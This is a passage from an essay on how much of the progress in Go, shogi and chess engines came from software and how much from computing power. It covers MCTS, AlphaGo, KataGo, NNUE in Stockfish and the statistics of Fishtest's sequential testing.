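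Sylvain Gelly, Yizao Wang, Rémi Munos and Olivier Teytaud developed MoGo, the first Go program to use UCT. *Modification of UCT with Patterns in Monte-Carlo Go* reports that choosing playout moves by local patterns made MoGo significantly stronger. MoGo also brought back Brügmann's all-moves-as-first shortcut, applying it within each part of the tree. Gelly and Silver report in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search and Rapid Action Value Estimation in Computer Go* that this technique, called RAVE, helped make MoGo the first program to reach dan level on the 9×9 board.

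With RAVE, MoGo played best at c = 0, that is, with no exploration bonus. The theory behind UCB had helped researchers get started, but they moved away from it because of their experimental results.

### What the tree added and what faster machines added

On an ordinary desktop PC, Crazy Stone won 25 percent of its games against GNU Go with 4 minutes per game, 32 percent with 8 minutes and 36 percent with 16. Oleg had lost to an older version of GNU Go by 31.5 points on average. Scores in games between programs of this kind typically vary by about 15 points, so Oleg would probably have won about 2 percent of those games.

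The rise in win rate from 2 to 25 percent corresponds to a gain of about 500 Elo points in three years, on hardware that was not much faster. By comparison, quadrupling Crazy Stone's thinking time gained it about 90 points, with a standard error of about 50. The new tree search does not explain the whole improvement, since Crazy Stone also handled captures better in its playouts. But Oleg had gained so little from its last tenfold increase in random games that more hardware could hardly have closed the gap.

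Crazy Stone's search tree would have added little to Gobble in normal play on Brügmann's PC in 1993. Crazy Stone began favouring good moves at a position only after at least 81 playouts had passed through it. Gobble ran a few hundred playouts per move, so it could have used this rule at only a handful of positions.

Testing the idea was more feasible. Brügmann could also run Gobble on an IBM workstation, at perhaps 100 playouts a second. If Crazy Stone played as many as Oleg, about 10,000 a second, the workstation would have needed nearly seven hours to do what Crazy Stone did in its 4 minutes for a game, and about four weeks for a 100-game match. Brügmann mentions that physicists let Monte Carlo programs run for days or weeks. He had also considered growing a game tree at random, but guessed that the tree in Go was too large, adding that he "wouldn't mind at all to be proven wrong".

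The compute-dependent view therefore fits the first decade fairly well, because an inventor put off the next step for lack of computing power, but it does not explain the final years. Bouzy and Helmstetter had enough computing power in 2003 but needed a better rule for combining the playouts. In 2006, Coulom doubted that a whole-board tree search was reasonable on 19×19. A year later, MoGo won the 19×19 tournament at the Computer Olympiad, according to Game AI Forum.

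Grace estimates that Go programs improved by about one stone a year for three decades, with hardware responsible for about half. The regression by Thompson and colleagues also attributes about half to computing power, though shared trends may distort the result. Grace bases her estimate on tests in which each doubling of playouts added roughly 100 Elo points, and less at higher levels. In one of these tests, from 2008, MoGo with 64 playouts per move was about as strong as FatMan, a weaker program of the time, with 1,024, so MoGo's better software was worth about four doublings in playouts.

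Computer Go improved faster after 2006 than its average rate over three decades. By the early 2010s, the program Zen had reached 4 dan on KGS, nine ranks above the knowledge-based programs. That is a gain of about one and a half ranks a year. Zen's progress from 2009 to 2013 was closer to one rank a year, so the fastest gains probably came in the first few years of MCTS.

Some of those nine ranks came from hardware. Developers often used bigger machines for important events, and MoGo's team ran it on 800 cores of a Dutch supercomputer. The new programs also scaled better with computing power than the old random-game programs, so part of the gain came from the interaction between hardware and software.

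MCTS programs improved unevenly. *Investigating the Limits of Monte Carlo Tree Search Methods in Computer Go*, by Huang and Müller, describes programs that were strong in local fights but weak when several fights went on at once.

### AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero

MCTS had avoided the need for an evaluation function, but DeepMind's AlphaGo used neural networks to provide one. A policy network suggested promising moves, and a value network estimated the chance of winning. DeepMind trained AlphaGo on human games and then had it play against itself. AlphaGo still used MCTS, with the networks guiding the search and helping to judge positions.

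AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, 4–1 in 2016. Thompson and colleagues count 1,920 conventional processors, 280 graphics processors (GPUs) and 48 of Google's specialised neural-network chips (TPUs) in its hardware, though they say the exact number is unknown.

AlphaGo Zero learned without human games or random playouts. Its single network had one output for moves and another for the expected winner. The program played itself, using MCTS to improve on the network's initial move choices. Training then adjusted the network to predict the search's move choices and the winner of the game. A better network made the next search stronger, which produced better training data.

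Thompson and colleagues give AlphaGo Zero a rating of 5,135, compared with 3,800 for the human champion Shin Jinseo. Much of the computing behind this gain was done before any official game. AlphaZero, a successor that used nearly the same method, trained on thousands of TPUs for several days. A fixed-hardware comparison would leave out this kind of compute.

### KataGo's cheaper training

Wu (2019) reports in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* that training his program KataGo took about one-fiftieth of the computing used for programs trained by similar methods, including ELF OpenGo, an open copy of AlphaZero.

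| Program | Training |
|---|---|
| AlphaZero | thousands of TPUs for several days |
| ELF OpenGo | thousands of GPUs for two weeks |
| KataGo, when it passed ELF | fewer than 30 GPUs for 19 days |

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) puts KataGo's total at 513 GPU-days on Nvidia V100 GPUs. If ELF used 2,000 comparable GPUs, its total was about 28,000 GPU-days, or about 55 times KataGo's, which is consistent with Wu's figure. A fiftyfold reduction in compute equals 5.6 doublings of hardware.

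Part of the gain came from getting more information out of each game. The winner alone provides very little information about a game of several hundred moves, so KataGo's network also learned to predict other things, such as which player would own each point at the end. These predictions were meant to speed up training, and the program did not use them to choose moves.

KataGo also alternated between fast and full searches during self-play. Fast searches let it finish more games, which gave the network more results to learn from, while full searches provided better examples of good moves. Wu says that much of the speedup came from changes like these, which are not specific to Go, and that Go-specific techniques increased it further.

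This gain took more computation to find than clause learning did. The published tests of GRASP took about two and a half days on one workstation, while KataGo's main run alone took 513 GPU-days, not counting earlier trials and failed ideas. That was little for self-play research, and Wu, the paper's only author, needed fewer than 30 GPUs. But he started from AlphaZero's method and measured KataGo against ELF's finished network, both of which had taken thousands of processors to produce. KataGo is therefore better evidence that a small amount of computation can improve such a method than that it can discover one.

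KataGo's use of computing grew despite its more efficient training. By 2022, its latest networks had taken over 15,000 V100-equivalent GPU-days to train, about 29 times the original total, and were even stronger.

Elo gains in Go measure progress against the usual opponents, which may not carry over to unusual ones. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* describes programs trained specifically to beat KataGo. They win by luring it into serious blunders, not by playing good Go. A single Elo number can't represent a program that beats nearly everyone but loses to a weak opponent with the right trick.

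KataGo's efficiency gains may not carry over fully to other games either. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) takes KataGo as its closest model for training a chess program with limited computing. It warns that the best division of effort depends on the game, because Go training may benefit most from finishing more long games, while chess may benefit more from additional carefully searched positions.

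## Neural evaluation on ordinary processors in shogi and chess

AlphaGo and its successors ran their networks on graphics processors or Google's TPUs. Such networks are far too slow on an ordinary processor for a chess engine that examines millions of positions a second. In 2018 Yu Nasu, a Japanese programmer, proposed a network fast enough for ordinary processors. He designed it for shogi, a relative of chess in which players can put captured pieces back on the board, and called it NNUE, for efficiently updatable neural network.

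Most strong shogi programs at the time evaluated a position by adding up learned weights, one for each relation between three pieces. As Nasu (2018) explains in *EUNN*, this is fast because a move changes only the relations that involve the moved piece, so the program can update the old total instead of recomputing it. But the sum is linear, so a given relation adds the same amount even in positions where it is useless. Nasu wanted a neural network that could learn such exceptions and still allow fast updates.

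### How NNUE evaluates a position

The first Stockfish network, from 2020, follows Nasu's design closely. It has two halves, one for each king. Each input combines that king's square with the type, colour and square of one non-king piece. For example, one input in White's half is 1 if the white king is on e1 and a black knight is on f6, and 0 otherwise. The 64 king squares, ten kinds of non-king piece (five types in two colours) and 64 piece squares give 40,960 combinations. A leftover from shogi adds one more input per king square, for a total of 41,024 in each half.

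At most 30 of a half's inputs can be 1 at once, because the board never holds more than 30 pieces besides the kings. Each input has its own column of 256 weights. For each half, the first layer adds the columns whose inputs are 1 to a column of 256 constants.

The program keeps these 256 sums from one position to the next. If the white king is on e1 and a white knight goes from g1 to f3, the program subtracts the column for the knight on g1 and adds the column for the knight on f3. It does the same in Black's half, using the columns for the black king's square. In general,

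v(new) = v(old) − (columns of inputs that became 0) + (columns of inputs that became 1),

where v is the list of 256 sums. Nasu points out that this is the old linear update extended to vectors.

A king move takes more computation because the king's square is part of every input in its half. The program has to add up that half from scratch, though the other half stays the same. A participant in the forum thread *Don't understand NNUE* explains that running sums would not help in the later layers because their inputs change drastically with every move.

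The program then makes the network non-linear by clipping each sum, setting anything below 0 to 0 and anything above 1 to 1. Two inputs that add 0.7 each therefore produce 1 together instead of 1.4. The program joins the two halves into a list of 512 numbers, starting with the half for the player whose turn it is. A second layer turns these into 32 numbers, a third turns those into another 32, and the last produces a single score.

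These calculations all use small integers. According to *Stockfish NNUE*, an article on a chess programming wiki, the first-layer sums are 16-bit integers, which the program clips to the range 0 to 127 so that each fits in 8 bits. The later layers multiply 8-bit inputs by 8-bit weights, add the products as 32-bit integers, and scale and clip the results back to 8 bits. Small integers suit vector instructions, which apply one operation to many numbers at once. With the AVX2 instructions that Nasu used, a processor can add 16 pairs of 16-bit numbers or multiply 32 pairs of 8-bit numbers in one instruction.

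### What one move costs

With all 32 pieces on the board, the first layer of the 2020 network requires the following work:

| Update | Additions and subtractions |
|---|---|
| Both halves from scratch | 2 × 30 × 256 = 15,360 |
| Ordinary move | 2 × 2 × 256 = 1,024 |
| Capture | 2 × 3 × 256 = 1,536 |
| King move without a capture | 30 × 256 = 7,680 |

Updating after an ordinary move takes one-fifteenth of the work of a full recomputation. Skipping the inputs that are 0 saves even more, since a program that multiplied every input by its weights would need about 21 million multiplications.

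The later layers need 512 × 32 + 32 × 32 + 32 = 17,440 multiplications for every evaluation, or about 545 vector multiplications on a processor with AVX2. The first layer takes 960 vector additions when computed from scratch, or 64 when updated after an ordinary move. By this count, the running sums cut the work of the whole evaluation by a factor of about 2.5. They also reduce memory traffic, because the program reads 4 columns instead of 60 from a table of 21 megabytes. Nasu notes that the older shogi evaluation spent most of its time on scattered memory access.

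### From shogi to Stockfish

Nasu's shogi network had 125,388 inputs per half, because a shogi board has 81 squares and the program must also track captured pieces. He sized the network so that a program could search as many positions per second as it could with the linear evaluation. His paper included no experiments and referred readers to the results of the coming world championship.

The design spread quickly among shogi engines. Chessprogramming Wiki's *NNUE* lists YaneuraOu, which won the 2019 world championship, and Kristallweizen, the runner-up, among the engines that used it. Both had adapted their search from Stockfish, which was good reason to think the evaluation would also work in chess. YaneuraOu's author, Motohiro Isozaki, predicted in 2019 that it would add about 100 Elo points to Stockfish.

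That year another shogi programmer, Hisayori Noda, built NNUE into Stockfish 10 as a proof of concept. Chess enthusiasts began training better networks in the summer of 2020. The Stockfish team adopted the new evaluation on 6 August and released Stockfish 12 on 2 September.

Isozaki's prediction was close. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* reports two large matches between the new evaluation and the old handwritten one. Outsiders tested whole versions of the engine. Larry Kaufman, a developer of the rival engine Komodo, reported his own match in *Stockfish 12 has arrived!* (2020), and the test series *SPCC* included another. The CEGT rating list, which uses many different opponents, also shows a gain, both in the fast games Schüle (2020) reported in *CEGT* and in the longer games in an October update, *CEGT* (2020).

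| Test | Games | Elo gain |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish team, evaluation only, one thread | 60,000 | 93 |
| Stockfish team, evaluation only, eight threads | 40,000 | 89 |
| SPCC, July 2020 version against Stockfish 11 | 1,000 | 112 |
| Kaufman, Stockfish 12 against Stockfish 11 | 500 | 116 |
| CEGT, fast games, Stockfish 12 | 1,100 | 98 |
| CEGT, longer games, August 2020 version | 1,600 | 75 |

Early results on CCRL's list of longer games showed a gain of only about 40 points from Stockfish 11 to 12, which puzzled people at the time. At the high end, Doggers gives an estimate of 130 points in *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger*. The Stockfish team's matches are the best evidence for NNUE itself, because they are the largest and change only the evaluation. But they are self-play matches, which tend to exaggerate gains.

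NNUE achieved this gain despite slowing the engine. *The neural network of the Stockfish chess engine* reports that speed fell by about half, from 100 million positions a second to 50 million. Kaufman measured a smaller drop, to 76 percent of the earlier speed, and found that Stockfish 12 still searched slightly deeper than its predecessor. Another participant in the thread suggested that better evaluations put better moves first at low depth, which narrows the search tree.

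The gap later widened. By August 2023, when the developers deleted the handwritten evaluation, it was about 250 Elo points weaker than the network, according to the Stockfish documentation quoted in *SF wiki exploration*. Part of that gap may have come from three years of adjusting the search to suit the network.

### AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero

AlphaZero, which DeepMind presented in 2017, learned chess and shogi from self-play. Leela Chess Zero, an open project that relies on volunteers' computers, follows the same approach. Both guide MCTS with a network much larger than Stockfish's. *Efficiently updatable neural network* notes that Leela needs a graphics processor to run its network and AlphaZero needs TPUs.

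Leela evaluates about 40,000 positions a second, while Stockfish with NNUE evaluates 50 million, 1,250 times as many. The two engines still performed about equally in Chess.com's tests in 2020, as Doggers reports, so Leela's more accurate evaluations make up for most of its disadvantage in speed.

The hardware also affects the choice of search algorithm. A graphics processor is efficient when it evaluates many positions together, but alpha-beta search usually needs the score of one position before it can decide whether to skip the next. NNUE evaluates one position at a time with little delay. Moving Stockfish's small network to a graphics processor would not help, because starting each job there takes too long.

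Leela seems to lose more strength than Stockfish on weak hardware. In a comment on *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, Hippke noted that Leela's rating rises slightly faster than those of traditional engines as computing increases, and falls faster as it decreases. Hippke suggested that neural networks may need a minimum amount of memory and so suit old machines less well. However, this evidence comes from one set of measurements of one neural engine, compared with Stockfish 8, which has no network.

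NNUE is better suited to slow machines. In Petersen's test, Stockfish 13 easily beat dedicated chess computers of the 1980s while searching only 300 positions a second. Hippke estimates that Stockfish 8 could have matched Kasparov on a 486 from 1994, but NNUE would have lost much of its advantage on that chip, which has no vector instructions. Evaluating an ordinary move would take about 18,500 arithmetic operations, so even at one instruction per operation, a machine running 68 million instructions a second could evaluate at most 3,700 positions a second. The real figure would be much lower, because multiplication was slow on a 486. The network's weights alone would also take up more memory than most PCs of the time had.

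### Where the training positions came from

A network learns its weights from positions that already have scores. Stockfish produced the scores for its first networks by searching millions of positions to a moderate depth. According to *Stockfish NNUE*, one or a few people could produce a strong network within a few days, without a supercomputer or a large community.

Leela's games provided better scores for training. In Leela Chess Zero's *Joking FTW, Seriously* (2021), a Leela developer describes converting a few days of Leela's self-play data into the NNUE format and training a network from scratch. Two months later, Leela Chess Zero's *The importance of open data* (2021) announced that Stockfish was using a network trained on Leela's data. Stockfish 14's network was trained on billions of positions evaluated by Leela and billions evaluated by Stockfish. In the forum thread *NNUE training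 set generation*, the engine developer Connor McMonigle says that Leela supplied the scores for most of these positions.

The Stockfish team reported in 2021 that a new training program could produce a high-quality network on a graphics processor in a couple of hours, but the amount of training data kept growing. In *Leela data worth +20 elo*, Dietrich Kappe estimated that 600 million positions were enough for the original design, while the one in Stockfish 14 needed at least 10 billion because it specialised in different phases of the game. Stockfish 18 used over 100 billion positions with Leela evaluations, and Stockfish 19 used hundreds of billions.

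At 40,000 positions a second, one machine running Leela would take about 29 days to evaluate 100 billion positions once each. If the positions instead came from self-play games in which Leela evaluated, say, 500 positions before each move, one machine would need about 40 years. Leela's volunteers had already done much of this work to train their own network, so reusing it took very little extra computing for Stockfish. An estimate of the compute used to develop Stockfish's later networks would still be too low if it left out the volunteers' work.

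### New networks in 2025 and 2026

The networks also grew. According to Chessprogramming Wiki, Stockfish 14 added the kings to the list of pieces, which raised the number of inputs to 45,056 per half, and doubled the width of the first layer to 520. A later version in Stockfish's *nnue architecture* has a first layer 3,072 wide, twelve times the original width. An ordinary move then requires about 12,300 additions and subtractions instead of 1,024. The design still avoids most of the computation, but the larger network uses some of the gains from faster processors.

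Not every release brought a clear improvement. The Stockfish team reported a gain of up to 20 Elo points for version 17.1 in 2025, but Schüle (2025) reported in *CEGT* that its rating list placed the new version 9 points below version 17, with a margin of error of 13 points. That result doesn't confirm the gain, but it is too uncertain to show that the engine got worse.

Stockfish 18, released on 31 January 2026 according to Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260131-1146* (2026), introduced "threat inputs". These describe pairs of pieces in which one attacks the other, so the network no longer has to work out attacks from the squares alone. According to the developers' notes, reproduced in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20251112-0949* (2025), the change took over half a year and more than 11,000 messages of discussion, and drew on work in three other engines, Monty, Yukari and PlentyChess.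 The change gained 13.9 Elo points on ARM processors, so it probably accounts for less than half of the 46-point gain the team reported for the release.

For Stockfish 19, in September 2026, the developers removed redundant threat inputs and added inputs for pairs of pawns. They also dropped a second, smaller network that had handled easy positions since version 16.1, because it played some of them badly. Training now accounts for the rounding to small integers instead of leaving it until afterward.

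### Idea, adaptation or stored computing

A fixed-hardware comparison attributes the whole gain from NNUE to software. This is reasonable because Nasu extended a known shortcut to neural networks and described the result in a six-page paper without experiments. But he also drew on evidence from Go, citing the success of large networks, which had taken a great deal of computing.

Nasu also adapted NNUE to vector processors by choosing number formats and layer sizes that suit them. The network's weights are stored computing, since they condense the results of millions or billions of earlier searches into a table that the engine can use with very little computation. The handwritten evaluation also contained stored computing, because developers had tuned it with large numbers of test games.

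The choice matters for Hippke's comparison of Stockfish 3 and Stockfish 13, which attributed five of the eight doublings to software. Stockfish 3 gained about 63 Elo points per doubling, so the 93 points that the Stockfish team measured for NNUE equal about 1.5 doublings.

| Treatment of NNUE | Software | Computing | Software's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counted as software | 5.0 | 3.0 | 63% |
| Left out | 3.5 | 3.0 | 54% |
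| Counted as computing | 3.5 | 4.5 | 44% |

If NNUE counts as computing, using the estimate of 130 points instead would lower software's share to 37 percent. Both figures are approximate because the value of a doubling comes from fast games with an older version.

Christiano's test is whether people at the time of the old engine could have afforded the computing used to develop the new one. They probably could have in 2013, the year of Stockfish 3. The Intel chip from that year in Hippke's comparison already had AVX2 and ran at one-eighth the speed of the 2021 chip, so three days of generating positions and training would have taken 24 days. That favours counting the first networks as software and keeping the 63 percent figure. On a 75 MHz Pentium from 1995, which ran Stockfish about 11,500 times more slowly than the 2021 chip, the same work would have taken about 95 years. In a comparison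 with engines of that period, even the first NNUE networks should therefore be attributed mostly to computing.

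## How Stockfish tests its changes

Stockfish's developers test changes on Fishtest, a network of volunteers' computers. Most changes add one or two Elo points at best, so finding out whether they help at all takes far more games than the few dozen needed to detect an improvement as large as NNUE. This testing is less visible from outside than the programming ideas, but it takes so much computing that Stockfish is the best case for the view that software progress depends on computing power.

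### From patch to merge

A developer who wants to change Stockfish submits a patch, or proposed edit to the code. According to Stockfish's *Welcome to Fishtest*, a program on each volunteer's computer then downloads the current source code, the patched source code and a set of opening positions. It compiles both versions, plays them against each other and uploads the results.

The patch starts with short games, in which each side has 10 seconds plus 0.1 seconds per move. If it passes, it moves on to longer games of 60 seconds plus 0.6 seconds per move. According to Stockfish's *Fishtest faq*, a short game takes one processor core about 30 seconds and a long one about three minutes. The maintainers also review the code, and they can still reject a patch that passes both tests. Stockfish's *Creating my first test* warns that a patch which adds significant complexity has to show a big benefit.

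### How many games one Elo takes

The Elo formula is almost a straight line when two versions are nearly equal. Its slope there is ln(10)/1600, so one Elo point is worth about 0.00144 of a point per game. To detect a gain of e Elo, developers need enough games to make the random error in the average score small compared with 0.00144e. If s is the standard deviation of a single game's score, the error after n games is s/√n. Requiring the gain to be z times the error gives

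n = (z × s / 0.00144e)².

Suppose 60 percent of games are draws and the wins are evenly split. Four games in ten then differ from the average by half a point, so s² = 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.1 and s is about 0.316. With z = 2, the number of games depends on the gain as follows:

| Gain | Games needed |
|---|---|
| 60 Elo | 54 |
| 5 Elo | 7,700 |
| 1 Elo | 190,000 |
| 0.2 Elo | 4.8 million |

Even these numbers are optimistic. A patch worth exactly one Elo will score below its expected value half the time, so a test that requires two standard errors would miss it half the time. Limiting the chances of accepting a useless patch and of rejecting a good one to 5 percent each requires z = 3.29, or about 520,000 games for one Elo.

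When the typical gain halves, detecting it takes four times as many games. Each success also adds half as much Elo, so each point gained takes eight times as many games.

### Stopping early

Fishtest originally played a fixed number of games. It now uses a sequential probability ratio test (SPRT), which checks the results as they arrive and stops once they are clear enough.

The test compares two hypotheses, for example that the patch is worth nothing and that it is worth 2 points. After each batch of games, it calculates how probable the results are under each hypothesis. The logarithm of the ratio between these probabilities is the log-likelihood ratio, or LLR. It starts at zero, rises when the results favour the better patch and falls when they favour the useless one. Debian's *SPRT.cpp*, the code of one implementation, sets the stopping bounds at

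log(β/(1 − α)) and log((1 − β)/α),

where α is the allowed chance of passing a patch that deserves to fail and β the allowed chance of failing one that deserves to pass. With both at 5 percent, the bounds are −2.94 and +2.94. The upper one corresponds to results that are 19 times as probable under the better hypothesis.

The points in Fishtest's hypotheses are "normalised" Elo, which is ordinary Elo divided by 2s. A given bound therefore needs about the same number of games whatever the draw rate, as Stockfish's *Fishtest Mathematics* explains. At the current draw rate, one normalised point is worth about half an ordinary Elo point. If b₀ and b₁ are the two hypotheses and b is the gain observed so far, all in normalised Elo, then after n games

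LLR ≈ n × (b₁ − b₀) × (b − (b₀ + b₁)/2) / 120,700.

The constant is the square of 800/ln(10), which converts normalised Elo into standard deviations.

One example is a patch from May 2025, recorded in a forum thread called *Stockfish*, that made a penalty in the search depend on depth. In the short test, with hypotheses of 0 and 2, the patch gained 3.38 ordinary Elo, or 6.66 normalised, over 31,648 games. The formula gives 31,648 × 2 × 5.66 / 120,700 = 2.97, which matches the value Fishtest recorded and was high enough for the patch to pass. In the long test, with hypotheses of 0.5 and 2.5, the patch gained only 1.18 Elo, and Fishtest needed 177,720 games to reach the upper bound. At 30 seconds per short game and three minutes per long game, the two tests used a little over one core-year, nearly all of it on the long games.

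How long a test takes depends on how good the patch really is. Treating the LLR as a random walk, as Fishtest's own estimates do, gives these averages for the short test:

| True gain (normalised Elo) | Chance of passing | Average number of games |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | under 0.1% | 59,000 |
| 0 | 5% | 160,000 |
| 1 | 50% | 260,000 |
| 2 | 95% | 160,000 |
| 6 | nearly 100% | 36,000 |

A fixed-length test with the same error rates would always take about 327,000 games. Stopping early saves the most games when a patch is clearly good or clearly bad.

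With current settings, a useless patch has a 5 percent chance of passing the short test and about a 1 percent chance of then passing the long one. If developers submitted 13,000 useless patches, about eight would pass both tests. Repeated attempts raise the risk. If a developer submits five useless versions of one idea, there is a 23 percent chance that at least one passes the short test. The project's guidance therefore limits developers to four or five tries per idea.

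Patches that remove code pass more easily, because the maintainers want simpler code and will accept such a patch if it is not much worse. The hypotheses for these patches are −1.75 and 0.25. Testing one can still take a lot of computing. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20250724-0756* (2025) lists a simplification that played 317,280 games in its short test and passed with 81,589 wins and 81,678 losses.

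### Paired openings

Two versions of Stockfish mostly draw when they start from the usual opening position. Fishtest therefore gives them a set of opening positions and plays each one twice, with colours reversed. If an opening strongly favours White, each version will probably win once. Counting the two games as a pair gives a 1–1 tie, which correctly favours neither version, whereas counting them separately treats them as two decisive results and adds noise.

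Pairing helped only a little with the balanced openings that Fishtest once used. *Fixed nodes games and the pentanomial model* (Laskos, 2019) reports a 9 to 12 percent drop in variance. Pairing helps much more with openings that give one side a clear advantage. In the short test of the May 2025 patch, the variance calculated from pairs was half what it would have been if the games were independent, so pairing halved the number of games needed.

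Unbalanced openings also leave fewer pairs tied. In one of the long matches in *Useful data*, Stockfish 17 played Stockfish 14, which had eight times as much time. With balanced openings, 92 percent of the pairs were tied, compared with 49 percent with unbalanced ones. By the normalised measure, one game from an unbalanced opening provided as much evidence as nearly eight from a balanced one. Choosing better openings took little effort and saved Fishtest a large amount of computing.

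### From six computers to tens of thousands of cores

Gary Linscott, a programmer, built Fishtest in early 2013. In *Beta for Stockfish distributed testing*, he asked for volunteers with at least four spare cores, saying that more processing power would make Stockfish improve faster. Linscott later reported that up to six computers had played over 400,000 games. The testing rules at the time required 16,000 short games and 60,000 long ones per patch, so this was enough to test about five patches fully.

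The network has grown since then. Chessprogramming Wiki listed 1,130 testers and 162 developers in June 2018, and a later revision lists 2,226 testers in July 2024. By the time of version 16, the Stockfish team could run tests on tens of thousands of cores. The tests of the May 2025 patch would take about an hour on 10,000 cores and three months on a four-core desktop. According to Wikipedia's *Stockfish (chess)*, Fishtest had played over 10 billion games by June 2026, using more than 20,200 years of processor time. That is about 64 seconds on one core per game.

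For version 15, the Stockfish team tested nearly 13,000 changes and kept the best 200, about 1.5 percent. The share of ideas that worked was probably higher, because developers often submit several versions of one idea. Version 15 was 36 Elo stronger than version 14, an average of 0.18 Elo per accepted change. The average is so low partly because some accepted changes only simplify the code. Confirming a single gain of that size would take about 6 million games.

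Fishtest usually overstates the Elo gain of a successful patch, because a patch is more likely to pass if its test results were lucky. Adding up the reported gains therefore overstates the progress between releases, so developers measure progress by playing the current version against an old release.

Wikipedia puts the gain in Fishtest's first 12 months at 120 Elo. *Useful data* has a consistent series for later releases, measured in very fast games with three sets of openings:

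| Release | Elo gain over the previous release |
|---|---|
| Stockfish 8 | 87–97 |
| Stockfish 9 | 40–50 |
| Stockfish 10 | 56–64 |
| Stockfish 11 | 24–32 |
| Stockfish 12 (first with NNUE) | 174–217 |
| Stockfish 13 | 65–78 |
| Stockfish 14 | 67–77 |
| Stockfish 15 | 42–74 |

### Computing per Elo

Volunteers' computers played roughly a billion games in the year before Stockfish 15. At 64 seconds each, the games took about 2,000 core-years. Dividing that total by the Elo gain gives the development compute per Elo point, which depends on how the gain is measured.

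| Period and measure | Elo gained | Games per Elo | Core-years per Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 15, project's figure | 36 | 28 million | 56 |
| Version 15, very fast games | 42–74 | 14–24 million | 27–48 |
| Versions 3 to 19, self-play figures added together | about 900 | 11 million | 22 |

The figures for version 15 are slightly too high because its development took less than the full year. The last row combines tests with different openings and time limits, so it is only a rough average. At an assumed price of one US cent per core-hour, 56 core-years would cost about $5,000.

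Testing a successful patch like the one from May 2025 takes about one core-year. The rest of the 56 core-years goes mainly to testing patches that fail, along with parameter tuning and checks on overall progress.

The number of test games needed to gain one Elo point has very probably risen since 2013. At the average of 11 million games per point, the first year's gain of 120 points would have required 1.3 billion games, more than a much larger network of volunteers played in the year before version 15. The first year must therefore have needed fewer games per point than average, while version 15 needed more. It is less clear whether the number has kept rising. If volunteers went on playing a billion games a year, versions 16 to 19 needed roughly 24 million games per point, about the same as version 15.

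The choice of openings could hide a further rise in the testing needed per Elo point. Stockfish 17 led Stockfish 14 by about 165 Elo in long games that started from unbalanced openings, but by only 72 with balanced ones. Progress also looks smaller against other engines. On the CEDR rating list, charted in the blog post *Stockfish* (2024), version 16.1 was only 24 points above version 15.1, although the developers had reported gains of up to 50 for version 16 and up to 27 more for version 16.1. By that measure, each point took about three times as much testing as the developers' figures imply.

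Without sequential tests, paired games and unbalanced openings, Stockfish's developers would have needed several times as many games to get the same evidence about their changes.

### A filter for ideas

This record can be read as showing that computing only filters ideas that people supply. Fishtest plays the games, but developers write nearly all the patches, and the ideas that add the most strength take little computing to test. Notes in the Stockfish code, reproduced in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20180401-0121* (2018), give estimated values for parts of its search. Singular extensions, which look deeper when one move seems much better than all the others, were worth 60 Elo, enough to detect in an evening on one computer. Razoring, which cuts the search short in positions that look hopeless, was worth 2 Elo, which would take about 48,000 games to detect.

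The release series also supports this reading. Between versions 8 and 11, the gain per release fell from about 90 points to about 30, although Fishtest ran throughout. The gain then jumped with NNUE, which was invented without Fishtest, and Fishtest was used only to measure it. Something similar happened in late 2025, when the developers added threat inputs to the network. Guier (2025) noted in *Stockfish 20251130 rocks!* that the lead over version 17 in single-core games had grown from 32 to 45 points in about a month.

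Testing accounts for much of Stockfish's progress, since it rejects more than 98 percent of proposed changes. The developers know the program well and submit only changes they think might help, but nearly all of these either don't help or can't be shown to help. Developers can't tell whether a change gains one Elo without playing test games. If they had merged every change that seemed sensible, the harmful ones could easily have cancelled out the good ones.

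The amount of computing power available also determines which kinds of ideas developers can find. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260510-0949* (2026) describes a set of parameter changes for very long games. They passed two tests at that length, with 78,172 and 44,360 games, but appeared to lose 1.5 Elo in short games. A developer with only enough computing power to test short games would have rejected them.

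### Progress with less testing

The start of Fishtest is the most obvious natural experiment. Before 2013, only the maintainer, Marco Costalba, ran the tests, and "testing was a real bottleneck", according to lucasart, another participant in the thread where Linscott announced Fishtest. In the following year Stockfish gained 120 Elo, more than twice the 50 a year that Grace found for the best chess programs over four decades, which includes gains from faster hardware. If the 120 points come from self-play, the comparison somewhat overstates Fishtest's effect. Fishtest also let anyone submit a patch and see the results, which attracted new developers, so some of the acceleration may have come from additional people and ideas rather than from more games.

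Smaller engines get by with much less testing. Terje Kirstihagen, who writes the engine Weiss, said in *ELO calculations can be confusing* that his latest patch had needed 23,000 short games and 13,000 long ones. At Fishtest's speeds, that is about 35 core-days, a tenth of what the May 2025 patch took. Chess Programming Wiki's *Sequential Probability Ratio Test* recommends testing for a gain of 5 points in engines in the top 200 and 10 points in weaker ones, compared with 2 for Stockfish. Testing for 10 points instead of 2 takes one twenty-fifth as many games. But weaker engines still have large improvements available, many of them already published in Stockfish's code, so their progress is weak evidence of how far the strongest engine could get without heavy testing.

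Komodo, a commercial engine from a small team with no volunteer network on Fishtest's scale, is a better comparison. It narrowly beat Stockfish in the finals of the Top Chess Engine Championship in 2013, 2014 and 2015, so skilled developers could evidently keep up with Stockfish for at least two years after Fishtest began. However, Komodo's developers could read every change that Fishtest had approved, so Komodo may have benefited from Stockfish's computing. Since 2018, Stockfish has won most of the championship's finals, and Komodo has not beaten it in one.

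Fishtest depended more on the number of processors than on their speed. A test game has a fixed time limit, so a billion games take about as many core-years on old machines as on new ones. Faster processors make each game a better guide to how the engine will play when it has more time, but they don't reduce the number of games needed to detect a one-Elo difference. Volunteers could run enough games because multi-core computers had become common and the internet connected them.

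## Automated tuning and machine-written solver code

On Fishtest, people write nearly all the patches and computers test them. In automated tuning, a computer also picks the settings to test. Language models have recently begun to write the code changes too.

### Searching for good settings

Solvers have many adjustable parameters, such as how often to restart or how aggressively to add cuts. Version 12 of CPLEX had 135 that affected its search. Algorithm configuration means choosing values for them that minimise the expected running time on some family of instances:

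θ* = the θ in Θ that minimises E[t(θ, i)],

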